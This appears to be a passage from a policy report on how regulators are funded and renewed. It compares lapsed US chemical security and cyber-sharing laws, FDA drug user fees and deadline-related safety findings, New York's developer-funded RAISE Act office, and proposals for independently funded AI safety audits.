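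The Senate has not passed its own version. A vote to begin debate failed on 14 July by 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. MeriTalk (2026) reported that Democrats opposed it and that their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited military action involving Iran and the bill's total cost, neither of which concerns cybersecurity.

Those disputes continued after the November elections. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the defence bill and defence spending at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain and warned of a greater risk of the Pentagon operating on stopgap funding for a full year. Congress had not agreed on a final text by 1 December. If it does not finish in time, it could add another short extension to the next stopgap. An extension to 31 March 2027 would give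 companies another 110 days.

Paul, who now chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has made it difficult to pass a separate long-term bill. Federal News Network describes him as a roadblock to otherwise bipartisan efforts because he wants a renewal to address his concerns about free speech. He will lose the chair when Democrats take control in January. He could still object to a request for unanimous consent, as he did in 2023, but Democratic leaders could then schedule an ordinary vote.

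### What the deadlines achieved

Renewing a law can improve it, as happened with the chemical programme. The 2014 act extended the programme, created a faster way to approve security plans for lower-risk sites, and gave whistleblowers a protected way to report problems. The inspection backlog and the officials' request for longer authority had helped to bring these questions before Congress.

Later deadlines achieved much less. The 2019 act only extended the programme, which gave Congress time to work on revisions. A House committee approved a revision bill in December 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*, but the bill never became law. Congress extended the programme twice in 2020. By the 2023 deadline, the responsible Senate committee had held no hearing, and Paul cited the lack of review as a reason to block the renewal.

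The deadline for the sharing law led to specific proposals, and legislators were working on a replacement when the law first expired. Section 1706 would add a definition of AI, cover the use of AI for cybersecurity, and require the government to maintain a system for sharing threats in real time. These are sensible updates to consider for a law from 2015, but more than a year after the original deadline, Congress had adopted none of them. The February 2026 renewal changed only the end date, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026).

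The 2023 deadline also gave Paul bargaining power. If the chemical programme had been permanent, his objection would have stopped a new bill, but the inspections would have continued.

### Longer terms and automatic continuation

A longer term means fewer deadlines, but legislators can still be unprepared for them. The sharing law gave companies a decade of stable protection, and Brown writes that they shared more information during that time, but Congress still missed the deadline. If Congress had extended the chemical programme by five years in 2020 instead of three, the inspections would have continued until July 2025, but a single senator could have blocked a last-minute renewal just as easily.

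Automatic continuation would keep the law in force if Congress missed the deadline to renew it. The law could, for example, run for one more year unless Congress voted to end it. US education law similarly extends many programmes for one year if Congress has not acted in time. A narrower rule applies to foreign surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. A court approves the surveillance for up to a year, and that approval can remain valid until its own end date even if the law expires first.

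An extra year would have kept chemical inspections going until July 2024. It would also have given the Senate time after its recess to hold the hearing Paul wanted and debate the bill under its ordinary procedure. An extra year for the sharing law would have covered both gaps and given companies clear notice of when their protection might end.

However, automatic continuation reduces the pressure to negotiate, because supporters of the existing law can wait. A law that continues automatically every year is permanent in practice. Congress could limit this by allowing only one extra year and by requiring an independent evaluation and a committee hearing before the original deadline. Even then, Congress might waste the extra time, as it did after the 2019 extension.

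In 2014, Congress revised the chemical programme while short extensions kept the inspections going, which suggests that it doesn't need a threat of immediate closure to improve a law. One case can't show that this would usually happen, but the programme's expiry in 2023 hasn't led to a better version in more than three years.

Congress could also let only part of a law expire. A regulator's power to write new rules could expire while its existing inspections and security checks continued during a renewal debate. The 2015 law already works partly this way, because its protection for information that companies have shared continues after the law expires. Congress could copy that rule for the US centre.

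## Fees from industry: US drug review and New York's AI office

The law that lets the US government charge drug companies for reviewing their products also has an end date, but Congress has renewed it all six times it has come due since 1992. The companies support each renewal because the fees pay for faster decisions. New York will soon charge the largest AI developers to fund the office that oversees them. Several groups also want developers to pay into a common fund for independent testing.

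### What drug companies pay for

A company can't sell a new prescription drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it as safe and effective. In the 1980s the agency had too few reviewers, and companies often waited more than two years for a decision. Patients, especially people with AIDS, protested against the delays. Companies had opposed fees that would go to the Treasury, but they accepted the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 because it reserved the money for drug review and the FDA agreed to deadlines in return.

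The FDA promises to decide on 90 per cent of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. For entirely new drugs, that period now starts two months after the company applies. The FDA faces no legal penalty for missing a deadline, but a poor record would weaken its position at the next renewal.

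In fiscal 2025 the fee for a drug application with clinical data was $4.3 million, and the annual programme fee was just over $400,000, according to RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*. Companies have good reason to pay. For a new drug that would earn $1 billion a year, the application fee equals less than two days of sales, while each month of delay costs about $83 million.

RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, also reports that fees from several industries provide about half of the FDA's annual budget. For drug review, the share is roughly two-thirds.

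Congress set a floor under the FDA's public funding so that fees would add to it rather than replace it. The FDA can keep the drug fees only if Congress gives it at least as much for salaries and expenses as in fiscal 1997, adjusted for inflation. The agency must also spend at least its 1997 amount of public money on drug review, with a similar adjustment. If the funding floor were $1 billion and fees raised another $1 billion, for example, a budget $10 million below the floor could leave the agency with $1.01 billion less. This gives legislators a strong reason not to use the fees as an excuse for cuts. However, the floor rises with inflation but not when companies submit more drugs or more complicated ones.

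The FDA still depends on the annual budget, because Congress must approve the collection of fees in each year's spending law. Congress must also renew the programme every five years. During the government shutdown in October and November 2025, the agency could spend fees left over from earlier years but could not accept new applications that required a fee.

### From the first talks to the vote

Each renewal takes about two years. FDA officials and industry representatives first agree on fees and performance goals, which the agency sets out in a commitment letter. Congress then makes the final decisions and must pass a law before the old authority expires, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains.

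The last round of talks began on 15 September 2020 to renew a fee authority due to expire on 30 September 2022, according to Citeline's *PDUFA Renewal Negotiations Nearly Complete, With CBER Slated For Major Resource Increase*. After the negotiators finished, the FDA, its parent department, the White House and the industry groups had to approve the text (Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VII Negotiations Completed, Commitment Letter Ratification Ongoing*). The House passed a renewal in June 2022 by 392 votes to 28. The Senate's version also changed the rules for cosmetics, dietary supplements and laboratory tests, which senators could not agree on. Congress put a renewal without those changes into a stopgap spending law, which President Biden signed on the day the old authority expired.

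Late renewals worry the FDA's staff because fees pay so many of their salaries. Federal agencies generally have to give employees 60 days' notice of a layoff, so the practical deadline is the end of July, two months before the legal one. In 2017 Senator Lamar Alexander, who chaired the Senate health committee, warned that the FDA would have to notify more than 5,000 employees if Congress missed that date. Congress passed the renewal in early August. In the summer of 2022 the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, also warned staff about possible layoffs. No mass layoffs followed in either year, but a reviewer with an offer from a drug company might have left before the renewal passed.

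The next renewal is due by 30 September 2027.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | Public meeting to open the process |
| Autumn 2025 to May 2026 | Talks between the FDA and the industry |
| 14 August 2026 | FDA publishes the proposed commitment letter for fiscal 2028 to 2032 |
| 16 September 2026 | Public meeting on the letter |
| 16 October 2026 | Deadline for written comments |
| 15 January 2027 | Legal deadline for sending recommendations to Congress |
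| 30 September 2027 | Authority to collect the fees expires |

The talks cover detailed questions about how the agency works. At one session in January 2026, FDA officials and trade group representatives, including people from Johnson & Johnson and Amgen, discussed safety monitoring after approval and the resources it would need, according to minutes in FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2026). Patient and consumer groups met with the agency separately. At their seventh meeting, a half-hour session on 20 May, officials told them that the industry talks were over, according to FDA (2026) minutes.

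The industry also changed at least one of the administration's proposals. The FDA had wanted a $10 million penalty for companies that ran the first human trials of a drug abroad. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reports that by April the negotiators had apparently replaced it with a $2 million fee reduction for companies that ran those trials in the United States. This is evidence of the industry's bargaining power, but the dispute was about where companies do research, not how safe a drug must be.

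The vote can still be difficult after the FDA and the industry agree. BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants ‘America First’ on the table* (2025) predicted that the White House or Congress would use the renewal as a bargaining chip, since legislators know it has to pass. American Action Forum's *PDUFA VIII* also said the harder part of the process would come after the technical talks.

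Congress has still treated the drug review fee programme much better than chemical security. Dow and BASF supported the chemical inspections too, but they could keep making chemicals when the inspections stopped. If the fee programme lapsed, drug companies would face long delays to products they can't sell without approval. The US centre and the UK institute have no comparable power over AI developers.

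### More staff and faster reviews

Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, KFF Health News reports. Drug review staff grew from about 1,300 full-time posts in 1992 to about 2,500 in 2004. The fees probably explain much of the drop in review times, because they paid for most of the new staff. But companies may also have learned to submit better applications, and comparing two dates can't separate the causes.

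Industry fees can also distort a regulator's priorities, even if they never affect a decision on a particular product. For the first ten years of the FDA's fee programme, the agency could use the fees to hire people to approve drugs faster, but had to rely on its general budget to monitor the safety of drugs already on sale. Congress allowed limited spending of the fees on safety monitoring in 2002. It removed most of the limits in 2007, three years after Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

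Fees did not protect the FDA from cuts by the executive in 2025, when the health department announced it would remove about 3,500 of the agency's posts. The department promised to spare reviewers of drugs, medical devices and food. Fees pay for much of the work on drugs and devices but very little of that on food, so they do not explain which posts the department chose to protect.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

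The best-known evidence of harm to safety comes from *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008). The paper examined the timing of all the FDA's new drug approvals between 1950 and 2005. After review deadlines took effect, approvals bunched together in the weeks just before a deadline.

They then took the drugs that companies had submitted since January 1993, when the deadlines began, and compared those the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with those it approved at other times.

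| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Company stops selling at least one dosage form | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 2 per cent of the other drugs left the market for safety reasons, for example, odds 5.5 times as high would mean that about 10 per cent of the deadline drugs did. The same calculation gives a little under 3 per cent at the lower end of the first interval and about 36 per cent at the upper end. The intervals are wide because serious problems were rare, so the study is much better evidence that a difference existed than of its size.

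The study was also observational, because the FDA did not choose at random which drugs to approve near a deadline. Drugs with more difficult safety questions may simply take longer to review. However, the comparison group included drugs that the FDA approved after their deadlines, and difficult cases should be common there too.

Clark Nardinelli, an economist at the FDA, and two colleagues challenged the data in a letter to the same journal that July. They said the study was wrong about when the agency had reviewed some drugs, and that the FDA's records did not support the reported link. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data, repeated the analysis and replied that their main conclusion still held.

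In 2012, Carpenter and a different group of co-authors published a follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, using a larger set of safety measures. They again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before a deadline. Their evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines may cut short the final discussions about a drug. The follow-up makes it less likely that data errors explain the whole result, though Carpenter, an author of the original study, also led this one.

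The proposed letter for 2028 to 2032 would let the FDA extend a deadline once at its discretion (Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter*, 2026). That could help a reviewer who finds a worrying result in the last few weeks before the deadline. The trade group BIO supports the letter and thinks it preserves the review times that developers and investors rely on (MichBio's *PDUFA VIII*).

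AI developers who paid for government tests would probably ask for deadlines too, since a late release can lose them customers. A testing body could promise to report its findings by a set date without promising to call a model safe. But unlike the FDA, a voluntary tester could not refuse approval if it still had doubts at the deadline.

### New York's office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It assigns implementation to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul has named it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The final text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), establishes the office in statute with no end date.

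Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, if the model has a connection to New York. A company counts as a large developer if it and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $500 million a year. Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the office a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries give New York some information about unreleased models, whereas the UK institute can only ask for it.

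New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only from large developers. She announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The state's AI office can write its own rules, which gives it more power than the agency that oversees California's similar law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

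Hochul announced in September that registration would begin in November, ahead of the other duties (Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026)). The state has since opened its online portal, and large developers have until 1 January to register (The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*). DIGIT was still very small in September. Its first full-time employee was Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, though other department staff were already helping him (WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*).

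Large developers will pay for the office. Under New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the department will charge them "in pro rata shares" for all direct and indirect costs of administering the act. The department has long used this method. Its general funding law, in Justia's *2019 New York Laws* (2019), makes insurers share the cost of insurance regulation.

The charge has no end date, so the office will not have to negotiate with developers every five years as the FDA does with drug companies. New York's constitution still requires the legislature to appropriate the money before the department can spend it. But because developers cover the whole cost, cutting the office would save taxpayers nothing, which removes one common reason for budget cuts.

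The penalties for not registering are light. A large developer that fails to file its disclosure statement faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of revenue for even the smallest company in this group. A developer that doesn't pay its share can owe a penalty equal to the unpaid assessment. The office would therefore rely more on developers' wish to avoid publicly breaking the law than on the fine.

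### Dividing the cost among a few developers

The act does not state a budget for the office or a formula for the shares. Suppose the office employs 20 people at $300,000 each, including overheads, and so costs $6 million a year. Five large developers register, with combined annual revenue of $500 billion. The table compares equal shares with shares based on revenue. All the figures are invented.

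| Developer | Annual revenue | Equal share | Share by revenue | Share by revenue without developer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 billion | $1.2 million | $3.6 million | None |
| B | $150 billion | $1.2 million | $1.8 million | $4.5 million |
| C | $40 billion | $1.2 million | $480,000 | $1.2 million |
| D | $8 billion | $1.2 million | $96,000 | $240,000 |
| E | $2 billion | $1.2 million | $24,000 | $60,000 |

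If the department used revenue, developer A would pay 60 per cent of the office's costs. If A left New York or refused to pay halfway through the year, the office could lose up to $1.8 million, enough to pay 12 of its 20 staff for six months. The department could cover the gap by raising the other developers' shares, but that would increase B's annual bill from $1.8 million to $4.5 million, and B might well challenge the increase in court.

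Equal shares would make the office less dependent on one company, but would cost E 0.06 per cent of its revenue and A only 0.0004 per cent. Companies could sue over either formula. A court annulled the EU's platform fees for Meta and TikTok over the method the EU used. Premiums give New York an obvious measure of an insurer's size, but AI developers could argue over whether to count a whole technology group's revenue or only its income from AI.

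All of these sums are small for companies this large. The bigger danger is that a few companies can easily coordinate their complaints about the office's budget or inspections. By contrast, hundreds of drug companies pay fees to the FDA, and no single one could cause a serious shortfall by withdrawing. New York could reduce its dependence on these companies by collecting fees in advance, keeping a reserve of six months' spending and promising public money if a developer leaves. A reserve would not help for long if Congress limited state AI laws, because every company could then stop paying at once.

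New York also has a source of expertise that does not rely on the annual charge. In November Hochul launched an evaluation centre at Binghamton University, a state university, with $55 million in donations and capital. The centre will test AI models and help DIGIT review developers' safety plans, according to The Paypers. It will need regular income once it has spent the initial money.

### Common funds for independent tests

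Industry money can also pay for private auditors. Illinois will require independent audits of developers' safety compliance from the start of 2027. But if a developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor may lose future work by reporting a serious problem. The main proposals try to prevent this by putting someone other than the developer in charge of choosing or paying the auditor.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published by the Federation of American Scientists on 28 September 2026, proposes a federal clearinghouse. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would pay a fee. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, so a developer could not pick a lenient one. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal, prefer a clearinghouse to direct testing by an independent federal agency partly because *Trump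 v. Slaughter* lets the president dismiss such an agency's leaders.

They argue that AI safety claims still rely entirely on developers' own tests or on testers whom developers choose. This is slightly overstated, since the US centre and the UK institute also test models, with the developers' consent but without charging them.

An earlier proposal, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, would give the money to an independent non-profit. Developers and civil society groups would advise it, and assessors would need good security and a record of finding weaknesses in AI models. The plan uses an outside manager partly to avoid antitrust problems, which can arise when competitors pool their money. It cites the AI Safety Fund, which several leading developers and charities created in 2023. The independent Meridian Institute managed the fund at first,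 but the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, has since taken over. An arrangement like this may therefore not last without a law or contract to protect it.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers some evidence for separating auditors from the companies they check. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

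The researchers made all these changes together, so the results can't show how much random assignment achieved alone. Pollution measurements are also much easier to repeat than tests of whether an AI model can help with a cyberattack. An AI clearinghouse that copied only the central fund, without repeat tests, might not get the same results.

*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by the advocacy group Fathom, argues for competition instead. The government would set safety standards and license private organisations to check whether AI systems met them. Developers who took part would gain more legal certainty and a mark of trust. Competition could encourage better tests, but if developers chose which organisation tested them, the organisations might also compete to be lenient. The government would have to repeat some of the tests and withdraw licences from organisations that missed serious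 problems.

The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, is more worried about capture through funding. Its paper *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that no industry money should influence the standards for what counts as safe, and that companies should instead pay for testing tools that every evaluator can use. The clearinghouse's fee would conflict with this principle if it also paid for writing audit standards. A legislature could avoid the conflict by funding the standards from taxes and the audits from fees, but the standards would then depend on the annual budget.

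Another weakness of a voluntary fee is that a developer can stop paying after a bad audit. Suppose five developers each paid $4 million a year into a fund for 20 audits. If one left, the fund could pay for only 16, and the company that left might be the one that most needed an audit. A contract to pay for several years would delay this problem, and a legal duty to pay would prevent it. Listed companies in the United States already have to pay towards the board that oversees their financial auditors.

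Fees and accreditation can also keep newcomers out. The FDA waives the first application fee for some small companies, and New York's $500 million threshold exempts small AI developers. A common fund would need similar rules, since a $4 million flat fee would take 8 per cent of the income of a company that earns $50 million a year. Strict security requirements for auditors protect developers' unreleased models, but also favour large consultancies over university groups and small specialist firms.

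There may be too few qualified auditors in any case. A former head of policy at OpenAI founded a non-profit institute in January 2026 to promote independent audits, and Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) lists the supply of auditors among the institute's main problems. A larger fund could pay for training, but at first the money might mostly go to hiring specialists away from the US centre and other public bodies.
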